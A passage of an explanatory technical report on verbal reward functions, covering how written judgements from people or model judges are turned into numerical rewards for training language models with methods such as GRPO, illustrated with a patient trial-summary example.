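# Verbal reward functions: natural-language judgements as the reward in reinforcement learning

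## Background: rewards, policies and judges

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get larger rewards in future. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and control robots and, since about 2019, to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the classical theory, the designer fixes the reward function, the rule that assigns the reward, in advance. This rule has to capture everything the designer wants from the system.

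In much recent training of language models, a person or another model reads a response and writes a judgement of it, which may be a critique, a short verdict, or a list of criteria marked as met or not met. A verbal reward function takes a prompt and a response and returns such a judgement. Most learning algorithms still run on numbers, so the judgement usually has to be converted into numbers before the model can learn from it.

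### The Markov decision process

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations the learner can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $r(s, a)$, which assigns a real number to each state and action;
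- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

The learner's behaviour is a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything from the past that still matters.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is the robot's battery level, which is either high or low. In both states the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, it may run out of charge and need rescuing,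 and the reward for that step is then −3.

The robot's task is to maximise its return, the discounted sum of the rewards from some moment $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Both the transitions and the policy can be random, so a policy is measured by its expected return. The expected return from a given state is called the value of that state. With $\gamma$ below 1, the return stays finite even if the robot runs forever. For example, a reward of 1 at every step with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives a return of 10.

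Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and the robot finds two cans on its first search and one on its second, which leaves the battery low. If it then recharges, for a reward of 0, and finds two more cans on the fourth step, its return over the four steps is 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 2, or about 4.36. If it searches instead and the battery dies, the third term becomes 0.81 × (−3) and the return drops to about 1.93.

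Someone chose the penalty of −3, which means one rescue cancels out the reward for three cans. With a penalty of −1, a good policy would risk running out of battery more often, and with −30 it would hardly ever do so. Training does not correct the penalty if the people in the office would have chosen a different one.

States and actions in this framework can be arbitrarily complex, such as long lists of sensor readings, but rewards are "always single numbers" (*Finite Markov Decision Processes*). This rests on Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023).

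### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token, which makes it a policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the other parts of reinforcement learning apply. The prompt $x$ is the state, and the whole response $y$ is the action, which the model samples from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters adjusted in training. The episode usually ends after one response. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on that response, so there are effectively no state transitions. With a single reward at the end, there is nothing to discount, and the return is $r(x, y)$. Longer conversations, and agents that take many actions in a row, still need the multi-step formulation.

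There is one addition. The robot starts out behaving at random and has nothing to lose, whereas a language model arrives at this stage already able to write, and unchecked pursuit of the reward can ruin that. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( \pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \right)$$

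The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

The larger difference is where the reward comes from. The robot's reward is part of its environment, and counting cans is easy. No environment scores the helpfulness of an answer, so developers have to build something that does. Their first widely used solution was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The reward model's output serves as $r(x, y)$. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT and, with small changes, for ChatGPT. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's developers used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the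 reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

### How a number changes the model

Suppose we have a reward of this kind, and a model's response earns 0.7. We can't tell from that number alone whether training should make the response more or less likely, because 0.7 might be the best or the worst the model has ever done on this prompt.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, settles the matter by comparing the model's responses with one another. For each prompt the procedure runs as follows:

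1. Sample a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ from the current policy.
2. Score each one, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Change the parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable, with a stronger push for a larger advantage.

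The third step in symbols:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar{r})^2}$$

The standard deviation here divides by $G$. Some software divides by $G - 1$, which makes every advantage slightly smaller in magnitude, and implementations usually add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the group size and the variety of the group's rewards among the factors that determine how informative the advantages are.

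For the fourth step, GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its $t$-th token under the updated model divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clipping removes any gain from pushing that ratio past $1 + \varepsilon$ for a good response or below $1 - \varepsilon$ for a bad one, which keeps a single round of training from moving the model too far. With only one update per batch of samples the ratio is still 1 when the update happens, so the clipping has no effect and the advantage alone sets the strength of the push.

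The main attraction of GRPO was that it needed less memory and computation. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate the value of each partial response. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *DeepSeekMath* reports a run with 64 responses per question on about 144,000 questions, after which a model with 7 billion parameters went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. The rewards in that run came from a learned reward model, but the formula is the same if a calculator or a person supplies $r_i$.

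Suppose one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. More generally, when a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds, each success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Rarer successes therefore get larger advantages. For example, a single success among 64 responses gets about 7.9.

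Adding 10 to every reward in the group, or doubling every reward, doesn't change the advantages. They depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards within the group, so four terrible responses can have the same advantages as four excellent ones. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the comparison contributes nothing. *RePO* (2025) finds this problem especially on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the model. The rewards therefore have to reflect the differences between responses accurately, but there is little need for them to follow an absolute standard.

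Every token in a response also receives the same advantage. If a summary with one wrong number gets the same low reward as one that is muddled throughout, training lowers the probability of every word in both, including the good sentences around the wrong number. The penalty tends to concentrate on the words that recur in bad responses, but only after many samples. In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the related complaint that numerical values in general convey how good something is but not why, so the learner has to find better behaviour by chance.

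### Verifiable rewards and where they run out

The cleanest source of rewards is a program. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check: for a maths problem with a known answer $a$,

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ is equivalent to } a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For code, the check runs the program against a set of tests. Such checks take very little compute and give the same score every time, and a wrong answer gets no reward, however fluent its explanation. Lambert traces their rise through Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the research institute Ai2, used about 10,000 checkable prompts in a short final stage. DeepSeek R1 then made reinforcement learning on checkable problems a large-scale stage of its training, and Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models adopted the same approach.

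Written judgements entered training mainly because most of what people ask of a language model can't be checked automatically. No program can compare a letter of condolence or an explanation of a tax form with a correct answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) puts the vast majority of real-world tasks in this class. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide built almost entirely on verifiable rewards, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked. A reward model trained on comparisons can score answers to these tasks, but it usually gives no reasons for its scores. Meanwhile, language models had become good enough at criticising text to supply reasons. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say that verbal feedback is appealing because writing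 a reward function by hand has long been a bottleneck, while a correction or a preference takes one sentence to state.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues observe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that verifiable rewards have brought strong gains in mathematics and coding, while many open-ended settings rely on rubrics, which are lists of written criteria against which a judge checks the response. Even for a maths problem, a developer may care about the style or length of the solution as well as its correctness, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to check the answer does not settle what to reward or by how much. The same paper notes that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

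### A trial summary for a patient

A patient asks a language model to summarise the report of a drug trial. The request and the report form the prompt $x$, and the model samples three responses. A judge, either a person or another model, reads each response $y$ and writes a one-sentence verdict $v$.

| Response | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A | "Accurate and easy to read, but it leaves out the side effects." |
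| B | "Accurate and complete, but too hard for most patients to read." |
| C | "Complete and easy to read, but one of the figures is wrong." |

A program could do part of the judge's work by comparing every figure in a summary with the trial report and returning 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. A and B would earn 1 and C would earn 0, and GRPO would convert these rewards into advantages of about 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Training would then make A and B more probable to the same degree, although one omits the side effects and the other is too hard for most patients to understand. Counting faults instead would give all three responses the same reward, because each has exactly one fault. The advantages would then all be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

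To get further, someone has to decide how bad each fault is. Whether leaving out the side effects is worse than getting a figure wrong depends on the figure and on what the patient is about to decide. The dose certainly matters to a patient, for example, while the number of clinics that took part hardly does. The verdicts identify the faults precisely but include no weights for comparing them. Anyone who wants to train on these verdicts with GRPO has to choose those weights, much as somebody had to pick −3 for the robot.

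## What counts as a verbal reward function

In the trial example, a judge writes a sentence about each summary, and someone else decides how much to deduct for each fault. A precise definition separates these two steps.

A verbal reward function $V$ takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a verdict $v$, a piece of text that judges the response. A judge who reads the same summary twice may word the verdict differently or notice something new, so $V$ gives a probability distribution over texts, and each judgement is a sample from it:

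$$v \sim V(\cdot \mid x, y)$$

A reading rule $h$ then turns the verdict into something a learning algorithm can use:

$$u = h(x, y, v)$$

If $u$ is a single number, the reading rule is a scalarisation. Alternatively, $u$ could be an estimate of some hidden quantity, or the text itself, placed where the training procedure can use it.

Suppose a judge evaluates response A, the summary that omits the side effects, many times. In 70% of its judgements it criticizes the omission, and in the rest it misses the omission and writes only praise. A reading rule that scores the criticism at 0.4 and the praise at 0.9 gives an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. A stricter rule that scores the criticism at 0 gives 0.27, although the judge hasn't changed.

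Papers use different notation for these objects. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses $c$ for a piece of feedback, while *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses it for a criterion that a response either meets or fails. This report uses $V$, $v$ and $h$ only to compare methods across papers.

Once the judgement is scalarised, the learner receives only a number, so $V$ and $h$ together are an ordinary reward function with some noise, and GRPO would run unchanged. The separation still matters when setting up training, because either part can change without the other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubrics, uses this separation in its controlled comparisons, keeping the criteria and the training algorithm constant and varying only the rule that combines the judge's verdicts.

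### Three jobs that a number does

A numerical reward ranks outcomes, adds up over time and averages over chance. Text does none of these by itself.

A numerical reward gives every response a score, so any two responses are either tied or ranked, even if nobody has compared them. Natural-language verdicts rank only some pairs, so they might place an accurate, complete and readable summary clearly above both an inaccurate one and a hard-to-read one without ranking those two against each other.

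Being able to add rewards matters when behaviour extends over several steps. The soda-can robot can weigh the penalty for a rescue against the reward for cans it collects later because both are on the same scale. If a patient asks five questions about the trial and a judge comments on each answer, joining the comments doesn't produce a total. Someone still has to decide whether one wrong dose outweighs four clear explanations.

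Comparing models by their average reward requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as how they rank. Suppose one model writes a perfect summary nine times out of ten and gets the dose dangerously wrong the tenth time, while another always writes a correct but dull one. If a perfect summary scores 1, a dull one 0.7 and a dangerous one 0, the erratic model averages 0.9, which beats the other model's 0.7. If a dangerous summary scores −5 instead, the erratic model averages only 0.4 and falls behind. Both scales rank the three kinds of summary in the same order, but the different distances between scores change which model does better. GRPO's advantages also depend on these distances.

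Prompts can substitute for the arithmetic. Feng and colleagues replace addition by prompting a language model to merge a description of the latest step with a written assessment of what comes after it. They replace averaging by prompting the model to summarise several possible continuations. Unlike a sum or an average, a prompted summary may depend on the order of its inputs. The underlying decision process in their framework also still includes a numerical reward, which is part of the step description given to the model.

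### Four roles of language

Language can describe the task, provide the source for reward code, serve as evidence about a reward, or be the reward signal itself.

Task descriptions entered reinforcement learning well before today's language models. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game. They set 15 tasks, each with a reward of 1 for reaching a certain position and 0 otherwise, which gives a beginner almost nothing to learn from. Reward shaping is the practice of adding small rewards for progress, and Goyal and colleagues derived theirs from an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". A neural network estimated the probability $p_R$ that the agent's actions so far were related to the instruction, and the probability $p_U$ that they were not. With $\phi_t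 = p_R - p_U$ as the measure of progress at step $t$, the extra reward was

$$\gamma \phi_t - \phi_{t-1}$$

In the discounted sum over a run, the intermediate values of $\phi$ cancel, so the agent can't gain extra reward by repeating the same progress. A policy optimal for the original task stays optimal with the extra reward. After 500,000 steps of training, agents with an instruction had completed 1,529 episodes on average, against 903 for agents without one. Learning was significantly faster on 11 of the tasks and slower on one. However, the network's only information about the agent's behaviour was how often the agent had taken each action, so it could connect the instruction with jumping and moving left but could not detect a skull.

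This is a precursor to verbal reward functions rather than an example of one, because the instruction doesn't depend on what the agent does and the feedback after each step is a number.

Reward code takes the translation from words to numbers out of the training run altogether. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a written description of a robot task, together with source code for the simulated environment, and asked for a reward function in Python. Formally, given a task description $l$, the aim is to find the reward code $R$ that maximises

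$$F(\mathcal{A}(R))$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that results from training on $R$, and $F$ measures how well that policy performs the task. The search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate that runs without errors, and scores the policy with $F$.
3. An automatic summary records how each component of the best candidate's reward changed during training.
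4. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 new candidates based on the best one so far.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds. One of the resulting functions, for turning an object in a robot hand, is 0.5 times a reward for the right orientation, plus 0.3 times a reward for keeping the fingertips close, minus 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. On 24 of 29 tasks, the generated rewards did at least as well as those the tasks' designers wrote.

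GPT-4 chose the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search also depended on $F$, a number supplied by the benchmark. On the 20 tasks with two robot hands, $F$ was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Once the code is finished, it computes the reward from the robot's behaviour without using any text, so the result is an ordinary reward function written by GPT-4. Work on the idea continues. *RF-Agent* (2026) treats writing a reward function as an action and searches through a tree of such actions, and *R^2E* (2026) divides the writing among specialised roles.

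*medR* (2026), which concerns learning treatment policies from past patients' records, illustrates the difference between judging behaviour and writing a reward function. In one of its comparison methods, a language model reads a patient's whole record, including whether the patient survived, and distributes +15 or −15 points among the decisions it considers crucial. This model would be a verbal reward function if it wrote a comment on each decision instead of awarding points. In another comparison method, the model writes a Python reward function from the task description and a list of the available measurements. It wouldn't be a verbal reward function however much it wrote, because it never reads an individual record and so doesn't judge any treatment decisions.

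Text can respond to particular behaviour and serve as evidence about a reward without being the reward itself. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) treats feedback this way. The learner never observes the reward, and the text helps the learner work it out. If the text is itself the reward signal, there is no hidden reward for the learner to discover.

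A judge's verdict can serve as evidence or as the reward signal, and the two uses lead to different results when the judge makes a mistake. Suppose the judge marks a correct dose as wrong. A learner that treats the verdict as evidence can discount it when other evidence points the other way. If the learner treats the verdict as the reward signal, it will avoid the correct dose in future, which is an improvement by the only standard it has. The judge counts as a verbal reward function in both cases because it takes a prompt and a response and returns a text.

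### Wider and narrower meanings of "verbal reinforcement"

Tayal and colleagues divide the field into three categories by when language takes effect and what it changes. The grounding signal defines the task before any policy runs. Deliberative feedback improves an answer while the model is working on it, without changing the model's parameters. The learning signal changes the parameters through training. One of their examples is an agent that repairs software. A written bug report defines its task, it reads error messages while revising its work, and its developers later train it on the record of its successes and failures.

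| Role of the text | In the trial example | Verbal reward function? | Category in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the task | "Summarise this report for a patient and include the side effects." | No | Grounding signal |
| Source for reward code | The same instruction, from which a model writes a program that checks the summary | No | Grounding signal |
| Evidence about a reward | "It leaves out the side effects", as a clue to how well the summary serves the patient | Yes | Deliberative feedback or learning signal |
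| The reward signal itself | The same comment, as the standard the model has to satisfy | Yes | Deliberative feedback or learning signal |

The survey's scheme is a good guide to how long a text's effect lasts. A comment that helps the model revise one summary has no effect on the next, while a comment used in training affects everything the model writes afterwards. For reward specification, it is more useful to know what the text stands in for, which the survey's categories don't show. The categories are also broader than the definition of $V$, because Tayal and colleagues include training on preferences, where the learner may be told which response people preferred but not why.

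The term originally had a narrower meaning. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used "verbal reinforcement" to describe how an agent improves over repeated attempts at the same task while its weights, the parameters that training normally adjusts, stay fixed. After each attempt, an evaluator computes a score, often just success or failure. A language model reads the attempt and the score and writes a note about what went wrong. The agent reads its most recent notes, usually one to three, before it tries again.

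With this procedure the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in AlfWorld, a text-based simulation. Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the notes helped more than showing the agent its previous attempt. On 100 questions about Wikipedia articles from the HotPotQA dataset, accuracy was eight percentage points higher with the notes than with the previous attempt alone. This is some evidence that the explanation itself was useful, although the difference is about eight questions.

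Reflexion starts with a number and turns it into written notes, the reverse of most methods. It still fits the definition if we treat the notes as part of the policy, as Shinn and colleagues do. Each note is then a verdict, and the reading rule places it in the prompt for the next attempt. But the evaluator judges each attempt good or bad before the model writes a note, and on HotPotQA it did this by comparing the answer with a known correct one.

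### Where the number is

Methods that use a verbal reward function differ in how they treat the numerical reward. Some extract it from the text. In *Generative Verifiers*, for example, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) have a model write a critique and then answer whether the solution is correct. The reward is the probability that it answers "Yes". Other methods, such as that of Xu and colleagues, assume that a numerical reward exists but is hidden. A third group never computes one. Luo and colleagues, for example, train a feedback-conditional policy, which learns to produce the response that would receive a given piece of feedback.

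| Work | Response | Feedback | The number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | $y$ | A critique $v_{\mathrm{CoT}}$ and a "Yes" or "No" | Extracted, as the probability of "Yes" |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | $\hat{y}$ | Marks $c_j(x, \hat{y}) \in \{0, 1\}$ | Extracted, from the marks and their weights |
| Xu and colleagues | $A_t$ | $O_t \sim f^*(A_t)$ | Assumed but hidden, as $r^*(A_t)$ |
| Luo and colleagues | $o$ | $c \sim p_{\mathrm{env}}(\cdot \mid x, o)$ | Never computed |

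If the number comes from the text, the rule for reading it determines the ranking, and the numbers can be added and averaged as usual. A hidden reward could also be ranked, added and averaged if the learner could see it, so the difficulty is estimating it. Without any number, someone still has to choose which feedback the model should aim for, and that choice partly determines the ranking. A numerical reward can also exist without being computed, since Luo and colleagues derive one that their ideal policy implicitly maximises.

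*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, sorts rewards by format into scalar, critique and implicit rewards. One of its examples of a critique is "The score of this response is 3 out of 5", a sentence from which a learner would need only the number 3.

### Hard cases

A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, may reject code with a message such as "missing semicolon on line 12". The message counts as a verdict if the learner uses its text. It depends on the response, and the compiler always gives the same message for the same code, which is just the case where $V$ puts all its probability on one text. If training uses only whether the code compiled, the reward is an ordinary verifiable reward, the output of what *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls a deterministic checker. Even as a verdict, the message covers very little, because code can compile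 without error and still calculate the wrong dose.

The text "7 out of 10" also counts, but barely, since it is about a particular response but the reading rule only has to copy the 7. In *LLF-Bench*, Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) similarly put numerical rewards into words to show that learning from language feedback includes reinforcement learning as a special case. They tell the agent to maximise its accumulated rewards and report each one as "You've received a reward of X." The sentence contains no information about the reward beyond the number, so an ordinary reward function could replace it.

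A thumbs-up doesn't count, because it contains no text. A patient who presses the button may have liked the summary's accuracy, its tone or just its length, and the button doesn't record which. Replacing the thumbs-up with "The user liked this" would satisfy the definition but give the learner no more information. Excluding the thumbs-up makes little difference, since it works in much the same way as "7 out of 10" in training.

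A rubric with a single item looks very similar, since the judge marks the item as met or not met and the result is one of two values. Rubric rewards are usually a weighted sum of the marks divided by the total weight. With one mark $c$ and a positive weight $w$, this gives

$$\frac{w\,c}{w} = c$$

so the reward is 1 or 0 whatever the weight. The rubric nevertheless counts if a judge has to interpret it. Suppose the item is "The summary mentions every serious side effect." A mark of "not met" then amounts to a sentence about what is wrong with the summary, which a thumbs-down never provides. To reach it, the judge had to decide which side effects are serious and whether "stomach trouble" covers nausea. If the item were "The summary contains the word 'nausea'", a program could check it, and the reward would be verifiable.

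In Constitutional AI, one of the methods that Tayal and colleagues cover, a model evaluates responses against a constitution, which is a written list of principles for a model's behaviour. The judgement that the model writes counts as a verbal reward function. The constitution is part of the judge's instructions and doesn't count, however detailed it is, because its text is the same whether a response is excellent or dangerous. Two models that share a constitution are different verbal reward functions if they judge the same response differently. For example, both may read the principle that answers shouldn't alarm patients unnecessarily, but disagree about whether a summary that mentions a rare but fatal side effect follows it.

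## Turning a written verdict into a number

A judge may write a whole paragraph about a trial summary, but GRPO needs one number per response. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique and then a short label, such as "Yes", "7" or "A", and the training procedure takes the reward from the label. An ordinary reward model, such as the one used to train InstructGPT, produces only a score. GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues built to check solutions to maths and word puzzles, was an early generative reward model. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 among later models that also write out their reasoning before they choose.

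### A critique, then a label

GenRM generates a step-by-step critique of the proposed solution. After the critique comes a fixed question, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability that the model's next token is "Yes".

In one problem, a man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 a month and two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying those two together. The proposed solution misses the word "each", so it puts the pair at $8 and his savings at $42 instead of $34. A conventional verifier, which writes no critique, scored this solution 0.999. GenRM, whose critique included the correct cost of $16 for the pair, scored it 0.0015.

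If $c$ is the critique and $\ell$ is the label, the probability of the whole verdict is

$$P(c, \ell \mid x, y) = P(c \mid x, y)\; P(\ell \mid x, y, c)$$

The label depends on the critique that precedes it, so a judge that has just described an error will probably answer "No". The overall probability of a label is a sum over every critique the judge might have written:

$$P(\ell \mid x, y) = \sum_c P(c \mid x, y)\; P(\ell \mid x, y, c)$$

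The judge whose critiques mention summary A's missing side effects only 70% of the time might answer "Yes" with probability 0.1 after a critique that mentions the omission and 0.9 after one that doesn't. Its overall probability of "Yes" would be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, but any single critique would give a score of 0.1 or 0.9. There are too many possible critiques to add up, so Zhang and colleagues sample 32 and average the scores. Using these averages to choose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of GSM8K problems with a correct answer from 73% to 93.4%.

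### Reading the label

Developers usually convert labels into rewards in one of these ways:

- They copy the score that the judge writes, so "7" becomes 7.
- They use the probabilities behind the label. For a yes-or-no question, the reward is the probability of "Yes". For a score from 1 to $K$, it is the mean, $\sum_k k\,P(\ell = k)$.
- They sample several critiques and average the scores that follow.
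- They have the judge compare responses in pairs and convert the wins into scores.

The choice can affect which response wins. Suppose a judge scores two more summaries, D and E, out of ten. D gets 7 with probability 0.5, 8 with probability 0.3 and 3 with probability 0.2, because the judge objects to the dose in a fifth of its critiques. E gets 7 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2.

| Reading rule | D | E | Better summary |
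|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Mean score | 6.5 | 6.8 | E |
| Mean minus a penalty for low scores | 4.9 | 6.4 | E |
| Chance of the higher score if the judge scores each once | 40% | 20% | D |

The penalty in the third row is $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu - X, 0)^2]}$, where $X$ is the score and $\mu$ its mean, so only scores below the mean add to it.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested all four rules on pairs of responses in which the better one was already known. They used four judges, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. Ties account for much of the difference. On the RewardBench dataset, with scores from 1 to 9, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 69%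 of those. The last two rules in the table came within one percentage point of the mean for both GPT-4o and Llama. There is therefore little reason to choose between these three rules on accuracy, though they can disagree about a case like D and E.

Asking for a brief explanation before the score often made the judges less accurate. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench, using the mean of its score distribution, fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. The explanations also narrowed the judges' score distributions. GPT-4o's average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039.

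The factorisation suggests a way to reconcile this finding with the GenRM results, which it appears to contradict. Wang, Zhang and Choi had each judge write one explanation, so its score reflected $P(\ell \mid x, y, c)$ for a single $c$ and left out the uncertainty about which explanation to write. Averaging over 32 critiques includes that uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues also trained their judge for the task, which may matter just as much.

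Pairwise labels must first be converted into a score for each response. If a judge compares four summaries in all six pairs, a summary that wins two of its three comparisons can get a score of 2/3. Comparing every pair of 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, but a double-elimination tournament, in which a response drops out after its second loss, needs only 30 or 31. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses such a tournament to obtain scores for GRPO. Pairwise labels can also form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in which case no set of scores agrees with all of them.

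### What one number leaves out

If the judge gives 6 out of ten both to a summary that omits the side effects and to one that is too hard to read, training treats the two faults as identical. A score out of ten has ten possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information. A checklist of 20 possible faults, each present or absent, can carry up to 20 bits. Token probabilities give a finer number than a written score, but the extra digits reflect the judge's confidence and do not identify the fault.

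GRPO's normalisation removes the scale of the scores but can't restore the lost content of the critique, because equal scores still lead to equal advantages. Losing this content matters less over a long training run, because omissions and difficult wording occur in many other responses with different scores, and the model can gradually learn how much each lowers the score. It needs many more examples to do so than a reader of the critique would.

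Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured how much the content of a critique helps with revision. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B wrote answers to the tasks in WritingBench, and an automatic evaluator gave them an average of 72.33. The model then revised the same answers under different conditions. Revising without a critique added 0.97 points, a generic critique added 1.01, a critique of some other answer added 0.55, and a critique of the answer itself added 2.78. The same critic wrote the last two kinds of critique, so the difference between them must come from whether the critique matched the answer. Kim and colleagues didn't test a bare score, but it would presumably help no more than the generic critique did.

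Mixed feedback is hard to score for another reason: like the verdicts on summaries A, B and C, it includes no weights. Wang and colleagues describe the ideal score as a weighted sum,

$$r(x, y) \approx \sum_k w_k z_k$$

where $z_k$ is the response's quality on one dimension and $w_k$ is the importance of that dimension for the prompt. With weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for readability, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.8. Swapping the last two weights, perhaps for a patient who struggles with long words, reverses the order.

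An ordinary reward model has to infer these weights from thousands of preferences that don't record which quality decided each one. If the preferred responses in its data tend to be polite and detailed, it may reward politeness on prompts where only accuracy matters. A generative reward model can weigh the qualities differently for each prompt, and a developer can read the reasons for the weights in its critique.

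An average score also does not show whether the critiques disagreed or were each uncertain. GenRM gave a wrong solution to an algebra problem a score of 0.438. An average of that size over 32 critiques could come from 14 confident "Yes" labels and 18 confident "No" labels, or from 32 critiques that each left the judge 44% sure the solution was correct. Only the first case contains a clear disagreement to investigate.

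Summary D's mean of 6.5 combines readings that accept the dose with readings that reject it. D should score 3 every time if the dose is wrong, but if it is right, D's average rises to about 7.4 and beats E's. No rule that uses only the scores can determine whether the dose is right, but anyone who reads the critique knows to look it up.

Judges may also use different parts of the scale for different tasks. Suppose a judge scores three poems for one prompt at 6, 7 and 8, and three programs for another at 2, 5 and 8. If training pooled the scores, the average poem would look better than the average program. GRPO normalises scores only among responses to the same prompt, so both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

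This corrects for shifts and rescalings, but not for a judge who stretches one part of the scale. Scores of 1, 2 and 9 put three responses in the same order as scores of 1, 8 and 9, but the middle response gets an advantage of −0.56 in the first case and +0.56 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation can also remove differences that matter. Three summaries that differ slightly in style can get advantages as large as three that differ in whether the dose would harm the patient. Li and colleagues subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which preserves the size of the differences. This is reasonable because their rewards for every task lie on one scale, from −1 to 1.5.

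### Right label, wrong critique

Developers often train a generative reward model on pairs of responses in which people have chosen the better one. The model writes a critique, then chooses A or B. It gets a reward of 1 if it matches the human choice, regardless of the quality of its critique.

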